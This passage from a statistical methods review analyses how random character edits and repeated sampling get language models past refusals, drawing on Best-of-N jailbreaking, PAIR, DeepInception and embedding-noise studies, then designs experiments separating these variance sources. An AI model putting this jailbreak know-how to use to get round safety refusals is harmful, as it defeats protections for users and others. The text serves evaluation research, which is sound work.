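| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
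| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |

For Llama 3 8B, sampling alone added 21 points and edits alone added 25, but together they added only 35, less than the sum of the two. Many requests that get past refusal with one method probably do so with the other. We would expect this if some requests are close to the border between refusal and compliance and the rest are far from it.

Edits alone succeeded on more requests than sampling alone for six models, and sampling alone succeeded on more for Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 7B. This ranking doesn't show how much of the variance comes from each source, because it counts requests with at least one success and compares different decoding configurations.

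For Llama 3.1 8B, edited requests succeeded about equally often with and without sampling, while sampling more than doubled the success rate on unaltered requests. Testing this model only under greedy decoding would suggest that replacing characters doubles the success rate. With 25 sampled responses to each request, the same edits appear to make the model slightly safer.

### Edits that damage the request

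Vega and colleagues argue that random changes largely preserve the meaning of a request. That seems right for most copies, but an edit can change the most important word. If each character has a 5% chance of being changed, a ten-letter word has only about a 60% chance of staying unchanged. A model may not recognise the altered word, even though a human reader usually can.

A damaged word can raise or lower the measured rate. The model may ask what the user means or answer a different question, and a good judge would not count either as compliance with the original request. Useful compliance then falls even though the model is no more inclined to refuse. The model may also read the damaged request as a harmless one and answer it in full, which a careless judge might count as compliance with the original. The judge therefore needs to see the original request beside the answer, and a person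 needs to check that a sample of the edited requests have kept their meaning.

Damage of this kind might explain why edits lowered success for Vicuna 7B, which complied with most unaltered requests given 25 attempts. It can't explain the losses from strings at the start or end, which leave every word of the request intact. The model may instead have responded to the string itself, or the string may have made a refusal more likely. A success rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because refusals and confused answers both count as failures.

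Vega and colleagues also tested DeepInception, which is built around a fictional scene, and PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request over several rounds. Under greedy decoding, with one compliant answer required for success, PAIR raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B by 83.8 percentage points in 27 attempts. DeepInception raised it by 66.2 points in 25 attempts, and the best random change raised it by 25.3. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, DeepInception added only 7.8 points, compared with 19.1 for the best random change.

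Vega and colleagues caution that PAIR and DeepInception tend to weaken the user's request. In one example, the original request was for an insulting comment to post on social media. Llama 3 8B answered a randomly edited copy with a short insult. PAIR's version asked for something less blatant and received what read like constructive criticism, while DeepInception produced a story outline that contained no insult. The judge counted all three as successes.

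## Many edited copies of a request and what the edits add

Vega and colleagues tested 25 edited copies of each request on small open-weight models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested up to 10,000 copies and included large commercial models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their method edits a request at random, collects one response at temperature 1, and repeats with a new edit until a response counts as harmful or the attempts run out. Each edit shuffles letters within words, changes capitals and alters a few characters. These edits are much heavier than ordinary typos, but Hughes and colleagues chose their strength so that people could still read the result.

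The researchers tested 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the responses, filters removed common false positives such as very short answers, and the researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand. With 10,000 edited copies per request, at least one copy succeeded for 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent once without edits, one of the 159 succeeded with Claude (0.6%) and none succeeded with Gemini.

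Those figures combine the effect of the edits with the effect of making 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues ran three further experiments that help separate the two.

### 500 edited copies against 500 plain requests

In the first experiment, a repeated-sampling baseline, Hughes and colleagues collected 500 responses to each unedited request at a temperature of 1 and compared the results with those from 500 edited copies. They report the baseline only as a ratio, so the last column below is the main text's success rate divided by that ratio.

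| Model | Edited copies, main text | Edited copies, appendix | Reported ratio to baseline | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24% | 23.5% | 3.5 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 66.0% | 22 | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 56.6% | 3.5 | 19% |

The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about GPT-4o and Claude, probably because the two names are swapped in the main text. If the swap also affects the ratios, the plain baseline was about 2.5% for Claude and 19% for GPT-4o. Either way, edited copies did far better than the same number of plain requests on both models.

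The advantage is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because of how Hughes and colleagues estimated success at 500 attempts. They stopped each run at its first success, then estimated the rate for smaller numbers of attempts by repeatedly reshuffling the recorded attempts. Suppose a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000. A random reshuffle puts that success among the first 500 attempts half of the time, so the request counts as half a success at N = 500, even though the real run had produced none by then. A request that succeeded within 500 attempts still counts in full, so reshuffling can raise the estimate for edited copies but never lower it. The plain baseline had only 500 attempts, so reshuffling can't change its rate at N = 500.

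A request that first succeeded on attempt n, where n is greater than N, adds N/n to the count when it should add nothing, so the total excess is N times the slope of the published reshuffled curve at N. Estimating that slope from the appendix's figures for 250 and 1,000 attempts gives corrected rates of about 15% for Gemini, 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude. This reduces Gemini's advantage over its baseline from 3.5 times to about twice, while the other two models still show large gains.

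The stopping rule causes an error in the other direction. When the automated judge wrongly flagged a response, the run stopped, and human reviewers later counted the request as a failure, even though more attempts might have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues say this explains why some of their curves level off at large N.

### Only the average over edits matters

As in the experiments of Vega and colleagues, each attempt uses a fresh random edit and gets one response. The chance of success therefore depends on p̄, the average compliance probability over all the edits that the method might draw for a request:

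$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-\bar p)^N$$

Biroli (2026) also states in *Escaping Alignment* that, with one response per edit, the attack's success rate depends only on the mean of the compliance probabilities.

Suppose a model complies with a plain request with probability 0.002. In one case, every edited copy also has a probability of 0.002. In a second, half the copies have a probability of 0.004 and the rest have 0. In a third, one copy in 500 always works and the others never do. The perturbation component rises from zero in the first case to nearly the whole variance in the third, but the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 63% in all three, the same as for 500 plain requests.

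Edited copies clearly beat the baseline for GPT-4o and Claude, so the edits must have raised the average compliance probability of many requests. The first experiment doesn't show whether every copy became slightly more likely to work or a few became much more likely.

Hughes and colleagues instead argue that the method works by adding variance to the model's inputs, and suggest that the edits also make the outputs more varied. Taken literally as a claim about variation in compliance probability, this can't be right, because more variation around the same average would leave the success rate unchanged.

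A modified version of the explanation works. An edit shifts the scores inside the model, and the same shift can change the probability of compliance by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Suppose half of the edits multiply the odds of compliance by 20 and the other half divide them by 20.

| Plain compliance probability | After the favourable edits | After the unfavourable edits | Average |
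|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0196 | 0.00005 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

For a request that the model almost always refuses, the average probability of compliance rises nearly tenfold, because unfavourable edits can lower the probability by at most 0.001 while favourable ones can raise it by much more. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success goes from 39% to 99%. For a request that the model usually answers, the same edits lower the average. Random variation in the scores can thus raise the average even when no edit is aimed at compliance, but only where refusal is the strong default.

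Biroli has some direct evidence of this asymmetry. Most of his experiments add random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, instead of changing letters. In one test on Qwen 2.5 3B, he took 120 noisy copies of 30 harmful requests and found the direction in which changing the noise most affected compliance. The judge initially flagged 5.6% of responses. A small move one way along this direction raised the rate to 16.4%, and an equal move the other way lowered it to 2.2%. The average of those two rates is 9.3%, well above the original 5.6%. Moves in random directions changed almost nothing. The judge in this test was very lenient, so the flags are a poor count of harmful answers, but they show that equal and opposite changes to an input need not cancel.

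The results of Vega and colleagues only partly fit this account. At a temperature of 1.0, replacing characters raised attack success for Llama 2 7B and Phi 3 Small, which usually refused, and lowered it for Vicuna 7B, which usually complied. But it also lowered attack success for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that refused most. Edits may also shift a particular model's scores in one consistent direction, for instance if the model treats the edited text as suspicious or misreads it.

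### Edited copies at temperature 0

In the second experiment, Hughes and colleagues reran the edited copies at temperature 0, again with up to 10,000 per request. Attack success fell least for Claude 3 Opus, by 0.7 percentage points, and most for Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 27.7 points. Repeating the unedited request 500 times at temperature 0 gave almost no improvement over the first attempt in any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

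Hughes and colleagues call the difference between the two temperatures surprisingly small and conclude that the edits alone supply enough variation. The experiment does show that random edits can find compliant answers when the model makes almost no random choices. Under greedy decoding, p̄ is the share of edited copies whose single response complies. Even if that share is only one in 5,000, the probability that 10,000 copies include at least one that works is 0.86.

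The size of the loss is a poor measure of how much sampling contributes, because success rates change little when N is this large. When a request's average compliance probability, p̄, is small, dividing it by 10 has the same effect as making a tenth as many attempts. At temperature 1, Claude 3 Opus had a success rate of 92.5% with 10,000 copies and 84.8% with 1,000. Even if temperature 0 had divided every request's p̄ by 10, the success rate would have dropped by only about 10 points. The measured loss of 0.7 points corresponds to one request out of 159.

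Gemini 1.5 Pro was further from the ceiling, so its loss is more informative. We would expect a fall from about 50% to 22% if p̄ had dropped to between a tenth and a twentieth of its previous value, assuming it dropped by the same factor for every request. For this model, sampling made a large difference even when every attempt had a new edit.

Biroli also found that compliance rose with temperature when the noise stayed the same. For the 120 noisy copies described above, the judge flagged 3.1% of responses at a temperature of 0.5, 5.6% at 1.0 and 9.8% at 1.5.

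### Replaying prompts that worked once

The third experiment comes closest to measuring the perturbation component. Hughes and colleagues took edited prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one another 100 times, unchanged, at temperatures of 1 and 0. The first two columns of figures give the average share of these resends that produced a harmful response again. The last column is explained below.

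| Model | Replays at T = 1 | Replays at T = 0 | Perturbation share if p̄ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 10% |

(The published averages don't match these rows. Hughes and colleagues give 30% for a temperature of 1 in one place and 32% in another, and 47% for temperature 0. The rows average 28.6% and 32.8%.)

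A replay rate isn't the average compliance probability of all edited copies, because the prompts in this experiment had already succeeded once. A copy with p = 0.4 is twice as likely to get into this group as one with p = 0.2. Copies therefore enter the group in proportion to p, and each then succeeds again with probability p. For a single request, the expected replay rate is

$$R = \frac{E[p \cdot p]}{E[p]} = \frac{E[p^2]}{\bar p}$$

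where the averages run over all possible edits. Stopping at the first success doesn't change this, because the copy that ends the run is also drawn in proportion to p.

The variance of a single label for this request is p̄(1 − p̄). The part due to differences between edits is the variance of p, which is E[p²] − p̄². Replacing E[p²] with R p̄ turns this into p̄(R − p̄). Dividing by the total gives the perturbation component's share of the variance within the request:

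$$\text{perturbation share} = \frac{R - \bar p}{1 - \bar p}$$

If every edit has the same compliance probability, a replay is no more likely to succeed than a new edit, so R equals p̄ and the formula gives a share of 0. If each edit always works or never does, every replay succeeds, so R and the share are both 1. Between these extremes, the share is never more than R and is close to R when p̄ is small.

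Hughes and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. At a temperature of 1, differences between edits account for at most about 46% of the variance within a request for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a quarter for the two GPT-4o models and about 15% for the two Gemini models. Decoding accounts for the rest. The last column of the table shows how the estimates fall if the average edited copy complies 5% of the time. For the hardest requests, which took thousands of attempts, p̄ must be far below 5%, so the correction hardly matters.

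These estimates cover only requests that broke at least once, and half of the requests never broke for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also average over easy and hard requests, without the values of p̄ needed to correct each one exactly. Judge errors could bias the estimates in either direction. Random mistakes would make some replays of a working prompt look like failures and lower the replay rate, while a strangely edited prompt that misleads the judge every time would raise it. The edits were also heavy, and a single typo would probably produce less variation between copies.

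The formula doesn't apply to the replays at temperature 0, because the prompts came from runs at temperature 1. If the search had also run at temperature 0, nearly every replay would have succeeded, since repeated greedy runs mostly agree. The 51.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means that about half of the prompts that worked under sampling also get a compliant response under greedy decoding. Hughes and colleagues found that individual prompts at temperature 0 tended to succeed either every time or never, as expected under this reading.

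### Why a small share doesn't make the edits unimportant

Hughes and colleagues conclude from the replays that their method exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover prompts that reliably work. The second claim is right, since most prompts that worked once failed on most of their replays. But this low reliability doesn't mean the edits contributed little.

Suppose that for a hard request, one edit in 150 has a 15% chance of working and the others have none. The average compliance probability is 0.001, and the replay rate and perturbation share are both about 15%. Yet all successes come from fewer than 1% of the edits, and someone who kept sending one of the other copies would never succeed. The decoding component is large because even the edits that can work fail 85% of the time, so knowing which edit was sent still leaves the outcome very uncertain.

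The replays also help show whether the edits raised the compliance probability of every copy by a similar amount, which the first experiment left open. If they had, a replay would have been no more likely to succeed than a fresh edit, which is roughly 0.1% for a request that took about 1,000 attempts to break. Replay rates of 15% to 46% suggest that successful copies were usually much more likely to work than the average copy, although the easiest requests, where many copies work, must account for part of those rates.

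At least some of the difference between a noisy copy that works and one that fails is present before the model samples a token. Biroli recorded the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 3B after it had read a noisy prompt but before it wrote anything, then used a linear model to predict from them which copies of a request were more likely to get a flagged response. On requests it had not seen, the linear model explained 67% of the variation in the logarithm of the compliance probability. The same method explained 76% for Llama 3.1 8B but only 19% for Gemma 2 9B, where the copies differed less and the measurements were noisier.

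### Several responses to each edit

In the main Best-of-N runs, each edit had only one response, so the perturbation component has to come from replays. Biroli collected a full grid by making 100 noisy copies of each of 400 AdvBench requests and sampling 300 responses to every copy, or 12 million responses per model. He did this for two instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ran smaller grids on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an untuned Qwen model. All five models date from 2024.

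With M responses to each of N edits, the spread between edits does affect success. An attacker with a fixed number of responses can use them all on different edits or return to some of the same ones. Biroli proves that if a new edit takes no more resources than another response to an old one, using a new edit every time is never worse. This is because a second response to an edit is useful only if the first one failed, and that failure suggests that the edit may be a bad one.

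The loss can be large. Suppose 1% of edits have a compliance probability of 0.5 and the rest have 0. Sampling one response to each of 100 edits produces at least one compliant response with probability 0.39. Sampling ten responses to each of ten edits uses the same number of responses, but the probability falls to 0.10 because the ten edits usually include none that can produce compliance. If every edit had the same compliance probability, the two plans would do equally well.

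In Biroli's data, the first few responses to an edit were nearly as useful as new edits, which points to a small perturbation share. His fit makes it possible to estimate that share. He describes the spread of p over the edits of one request with a Beta distribution, the family of curves that Feng and colleagues use for the spread over requests. If its parameters are a and c, then

$$\text{perturbation share} = \frac{1}{a + c + 1}$$

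For a typical request with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Biroli gives a ≈ 0.41 and c ≈ 8, so the share is about 0.11. These values also imply a replay rate of 15%, about what Hughes and colleagues measured for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The next table gives approximate shares for each model, calculated the same way from the centre of its fitted distributions.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Judge | Perturbation share |
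|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding noise | Granite Guardian | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Embedding noise | Granite Guardian | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Embedding noise | Granite Guardian | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Character edits | Granite Guardian | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Embedding noise | Granite Guardian | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Embedding noise | HarmBench classifier | 0.7% |

Embedding noise leaves the text unchanged and produces inputs that no user could type, so it is not a surface variant. The row for character edits is the most relevant here because it uses the same kinds of edit as Hughes and colleagues. Its result is close to the one for noise on the same model. But Biroli tested character edits on only one small model with 100 requests, and he set the noise strength separately for each model, which affects the comparison between models.

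The choice of judge matters more than any of this. The second and last rows describe the same responses, of which Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli labeled 500 responses from a related run by hand and estimated that 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. So the 10% mostly reflects how often a judge that flags too readily raises a flag, and the share for harmful answers in that model may be closer to 1%.

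This is consistent with the much higher figures for the Claude models. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand, and their models were larger and presumably read scrambled text better. A small model that misreads a scrambled request may have a low chance of giving a useful answer to every copy of it, which keeps both p̄ and the spread small. The two sets of estimates suggest that the perturbation share differs between models.

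### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that success rose with N in a regular way, which they describe with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a\,N^{-b}$$

When most requests succeed, the left-hand side is close to the share that still fail, so under the law each doubling of N removes about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rates on text requests at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts tended to be too low for models with high final success rates.

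For any one request, the chance of continued failure, (1 − p̄)ᴺ, shrinks much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use the same data to explain why failure across many requests shrinks more slowly. The requests differ enormously in difficulty, so as N grows, the easy ones drop out and the remaining failures come from harder and harder requests.

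Suppose three requests have average compliance probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The expected share of requests that fail on every attempt is 75% after 10 attempts, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000. This share declines slowly, although each request alone goes from nearly certain failure to nearly certain success as the number of attempts grows about a hundredfold. By 10,000 attempts, even the hardest request has almost certainly succeeded, and the share is about 0.002%.

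Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p̄ = 0 is proportional to p̄ raised to the power b − 1, and, under mild conditions, only then. A heavy concentration of very hard requests makes b small, so success rises slowly. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data, with success rising faster than any power law. Every request to it succeeded within the attempts allowed, so it had no such group of very hard requests.

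Biroli disputes that a power law holds even in the other cases. In his fits, the requests' average compliance probabilities follow an approximately log-normal distribution, which contains fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the exponent should keep rising as N grows. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 0.33 at 30 noisy copies to 0.89 at 3,000. Doubling the number of copies therefore removed about 20% of the remaining failures at the start of that range and about 46% at the end. The exponent also rose under the stricter HarmBench classifier, from 0.13 to 0.65.

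When Biroli fitted models to 100 copies and extrapolated to as many as 10,000, his predictions of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The method of Feng and colleagues, which assumes a fixed exponent for large N, was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models. Biroli's method also did better under stricter labels. The difference matters less for the success rate, since mistaking a failure rate of 0.5% for 1% is an error by a factor of two but changes the success rate by only half a percentage point.

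Some of Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low, which fits Biroli's account but also has a simpler explanation. They point out that their procedure treated any request that had survived the first 1,000 attempts as impossible to break. When they gave those requests a small chance of success instead, the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, though predictions for the Gemini models became too high. Biroli's evidence against a fixed exponent is stronger because he measured the curve directly, but it comes from two small models and mostly from embedding noise.

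A related dispute concerns what happens at very large N. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a crossover from power-law to much faster, exponential growth when an attacker also injects a jailbreak prompt. Biroli saw a similar change in his data and attributes it to the limited number of requests. Once only the hardest request in a test set is still failing, the whole curve follows that request, as in the three-request example above. The change came later with larger random subsets of his 400 requests, as this explanation predicts. His experiments didn't use injected jailbreak prompts, so they don't rule out a different cause in that setting.

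Judge errors distort results most on the hardest requests. Among responses to the 20 hardest requests, Biroli manually checked 97 that only Granite had flagged and found that just 2 were harmful. The final steep part of the curve under Granite therefore mainly shows how long it takes to get a false positive.

### Newer models

Feng and colleagues applied the same kinds of character edits to GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, and to Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 HarmBench requests. With 1,000 edited copies per request, the success rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 92.6% according to the HarmBench classifier and 88.6% according to a second language-model judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 97.6% and 88.0%, respectively.

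Random edits and many attempts thus still got a commercial model from 2025 to give answers that judges flag. The figures can't show whether GPT-4.1-mini is more resistant than the models from 2024, because Hughes and colleagues reviewed their flagged answers by hand, while these rates come from automated judges. The main results also include no matched run of 1,000 plain requests, so they don't show how much the edits added to the effect of repeated attempts. A brief search found no study that repeated Hughes and colleagues' three experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026.

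## Designing an experiment that separates the sources

Researchers can measure the perturbation and decoding components directly by collecting several responses to each of several variants of every request. Biroli used 30,000 responses per request, but a much smaller grid is enough.

### Laying out the grid

The researcher starts with a set of requests, say 100, removes near-duplicates, and makes several randomly edited copies of each remaining request. The model answers every version, including the original, at least twice under one decoding configuration, with a new seed each time. A judge labels the answers, then labels a random subsample of them a second time. The researcher repeats the answering and labeling with the same versions at every temperature and top-p setting of interest.

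The edits should come from a fixed random rule, such as a 2% chance of a typo at each letter. If the researcher picks typos that look likely to confuse the model, the spread between copies will be larger than ordinary typos would produce. The judge should always see the original request beside the answer. The prompts should go out in random order, so that a busy server or an unannounced model update doesn't affect one variant more than another.

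It also helps to apply the same kinds of edit to every request. Capital letters might make refusal more likely on all requests, or they might raise it on some and lower it on others. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives these two effects separate terms in a statistical model. Adding requests averages out an effect that varies from request to request, but not one that all requests share. A study with one kind of edit therefore can't show how refusal responds to edits in general, however many requests it includes.

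Some calls will return an error or an empty answer, and the researcher needs a rule for handling these before looking at the results. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* treats the sampling variance of a question with fewer than two valid answers as undefined rather than zero. The same rule makes sense here, since one valid response to a prompt variant is no evidence that the model answers it consistently.

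### Which comparison isolates which source

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Two labels for the same stored response | Inconsistency of the judge |
| Greedy reruns of one exact prompt | Inference nondeterminism and judge inconsistency |
| Sampled responses to one exact prompt | Decoding component, including judge inconsistency and inference nondeterminism |
| Edited copies of one request, after a correction for sampling noise | Perturbation component |
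| The original request and the average edited copy | Shift in the refusal rate caused by editing |
| The same prompts at two decoding configurations | Effect of the configuration |
| Judge labels and human labels for a random sample | Systematic error of the judge |

The second labels can be used to subtract the judge's inconsistency from the decoding component. The judge's contribution to the variance is half the rate at which the two labels disagree, as with pairs of responses. If 4% of the relabeled responses change label, that contribution is 0.02, which is small relative to a decoding component of 0.20 but would be most of a component of 0.03.

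Relabeling can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. To detect such errors, people need to label a random sample of responses, including ones the judge labels as ordinary refusals. Suppose the judge labels 60% of all responses as refusals, and people label a random sample of 400. If people find refusals 3 percentage points more often than the judge does in that sample, the corrected rate is 63%.

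The correction has its own sampling error. If the judge missed refusals in 5% of the 400 and wrongly counted refusals in another 2%, the standard error of the 3-point correction is about 1.3 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on raw judge scores and describes software that includes corrections combining judge and human labels.

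### Checking that the variants keep their meaning

Romanou and colleagues accepted an edit to an exam question if it left the correct answer unchanged and removed no information needed to find it. They used a language-model judge and also had three experts label 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and risky edit.

A harmful request has no correct answer to check against, so a workable substitute is to ask whether a full answer to the edited copy would also fully answer the original. People who haven't seen the originals can read a sample of the copies and write down what each one asks for, and someone else can compare these descriptions with the originals. Readers who already know the original are less suitable because they will tend to see its meaning even in badly damaged text.

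The model may still fail to read an edited word that people can read. To test for this, the researcher can apply the same editing rule to harmless requests of similar length. If the model answers the edited versions as well as it answers the originals, it can probably read edits of that strength. If it often misunderstands them, some of the apparent change in refusal on the harmful requests probably comes from misreading.

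The researcher should drop faulty copies before seeing how the model responded to them. Otherwise they may be tempted to look for faults only in the copies with surprising results.

One faulty prompt wording can account for most of the measured variance. In a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Messing found that differences among four wordings of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the model chose a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

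### Estimating the components

Suppose one variant gets m responses, of which k are refusals. The obvious estimate of p(1 − p) is (k/m)(1 − k/m), but on average it is too small by a factor of (m − 1)/m. Correcting for this gives

$$\hat D = \frac{k(m-k)}{m(m-1)}$$

The sample variance of the refusal labels for one prompt variant is half the proportion of response pairs whose labels disagree. With five responses, it is 0 if they all agree, 0.2 if one differs from the rest, and 0.3 if the split is three to two. Averaging this variance over all variants and requests gives the decoding component. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also divides by K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of answers to each question.

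The perturbation component needs a correction in the other direction. The observed refusal rate of a variant, k/m, differs from its true probability because of sampling, so observed rates vary more than the true probabilities do. If P and D stand for the true perturbation and decoding components, the variance of the observed rates is on average

$$P + \frac{D}{m}$$

With P = 0.01, D = 0.20 and m = 5, the expected variance of the observed rates is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, five times the true perturbation component. With 20 responses per variant, it is still 0.02, twice the true value. The estimate of P is therefore the sample variance of the observed rates (dividing by the number of variants minus one) minus 1/m times the estimated decoding component.

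For example, suppose a request has four variants with five responses each, and the model refuses 5, 4, 4 and 2 times.

- The observed rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and their variance is 0.063.
- The four estimates of p(1 − p) are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the decoding component is 0.175.
- Dividing 0.175 by 5 gives 0.035, and subtracting this from 0.063 leaves a perturbation component of 0.028.

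Perturbation therefore accounts for about 14% of the variance within this request. The uncorrected figure of 0.063 would have put it at 27%.

For a single request, the estimate can be negative. If the model refuses four times out of five on every variant, the observed rates have no variance, and subtracting 0.2/5 gives −0.04. The researcher should keep negative values when averaging over requests, because replacing them with zero would remove the low errors but keep the high ones, making the average too large.

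The variance between requests needs a similar correction, because each request's average is an estimate. The researcher calculates the variance of the observed variant rates within each request, averages it across requests, divides by the number of variants per request, and subtracts the result from the variance of the request averages.

Wang shows that running the whole test several times and measuring how much the overall refusal rate changes uses the data very inefficiently. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on the results for individual questions.

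### Spending a fixed number of responses

With R requests, V variants of each and m responses to each variant, the squared standard error of the average refusal rate on those requests is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\frac{P}{V} + \frac{D}{Vm}\right)$$

For a fixed total number of responses, the second term stays the same however the responses are divided between variants and repeats, while the first term shrinks as V grows. If estimating the average refusal rate were the only goal, the best plan would be to collect one response to each of as many variants as possible.

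The next table compares plans for 100 requests and 5,000 responses, with the true components again at 0.01 and 0.20. The last column assumes that half of each request's variants have a refusal probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. For simplicity, the original counts as one more random variant.

| Variants per request | Responses per variant | Standard error of the refusal rate | Standard error of the perturbation component (true value 0.010) |
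|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.65 points | No estimate possible |
| 25 | 2 | 0.66 points | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.71 points | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.77 points | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.95 points | 0.0024 |

Using 10 variants with five responses each, instead of 50 variants with one response each, raises the standard error of the refusal rate by only 0.06 points. It also lets the researcher estimate the perturbation component well enough to distinguish a value of 0.01 from zero. Separating the components requires at least two responses per variant, but two give a much noisier estimate than five.

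Estimating the shift caused by editing needs a different allocation of responses, because the shift compares one prompt with the average of many. With nine edited copies and the original at five responses each, the standard error of the shift is 2.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from the five responses to the original. If the original instead gets 25 responses and five edited copies get five each, the standard error falls to 1.3 points with the same total of 50 responses. However, the standard error of the perturbation component, calculated from the edited copies alone, rises from about 0.0027 to 0.0037.

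These calculations leave out the judge, which may be a larger source of error than either component. Messing studied three judge models on 141 stored responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The responses came from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeated labels would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and cut the error by only another 5%.

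In the same study, wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Each item was one fixed response, so the wordings must be those of the instructions to the judge. The experiment therefore shows how much labels depend on the judge, not how often the models would have refused if the requests had contained typos.

Messing recommends a small pilot before the main study, since the components differ between applications. A pilot with 20 requests, five variants of each request and five responses to each variant takes 500 responses per configuration. A researcher can then put the pilot's estimates of P and D into the formula above to compare designs. Collecting 5,000 responses at every combination of four temperatures and two top-p settings takes 40,000 responses, so a researcher with little money might collect the full 5,000 only at the setting that users get by default.

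### Why a fixed seed doesn't hold the randomness constant

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used in decoding, but the token that each number selects depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which change with the prompt. Some researchers use the same seed for every variant, hoping to isolate the effect of the prompt, but decoding randomness can still contribute to differences in the responses.

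Suppose the software gives each possible first token a segment of the range from 0 to 1, with a length equal to the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the random number. With the original request, a refusing token covers 0 to 0.7 and a complying one covers 0.7 to 1. With a variant, one refusing token covers 0 to 0.5, the complying token covers 0.5 to 0.8, and a second refusing token covers 0.8 to 1. If the first token decides the outcome, both prompts have a refusal probability of 0.7. But the same random number, 0.65, produces a refusal for the original and compliance for the variant.

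A longer response gives the two texts many more chances to diverge. After the first different token, the same random numbers select words in different sentences, and the responses soon behave much like independent draws. Two variants that each have a refusal probability of 0.7 would then receive different labels about 42% of the time, even if they share a seed and the typo doesn't affect refusal.

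Testing every prompt variant with the same fixed seed is a mistake that is hard to notice, because repeating the unchanged prompt with that seed usually gives the same response. The researcher sees no variation when the prompt stays the same and a lot when it changes, and concludes that the prompt caused all of it. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle, because it works only on exactly the same model. The remedy is to use many seeds for each variant and compare the refusal rates. The seeds should also differ between requests, since the usual formulas assume that random draws are independent across requests.

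### Why greedy decoding alone can't give the split

As in the earlier ten-variant example, greedy decoding removes the decoding component, so any variation within a request counts as perturbation.

Miller gives an example that applies directly to prompt variants. Suppose the variants' refusal probabilities at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first token determines the outcome. The perturbation component of the variance is then 1/12 and the decoding component is 1/6. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and those below become 0, so the perturbation component triples to 1/4 and the decoding component falls to 0. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so greedy decoding only moves variance from the decoding component to the perturbation component.

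Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their mean is 2/3. At temperature 0, three quarters of them become 1 and the rest become 0, so the mean rises to 0.75. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends averaging several answers instead.

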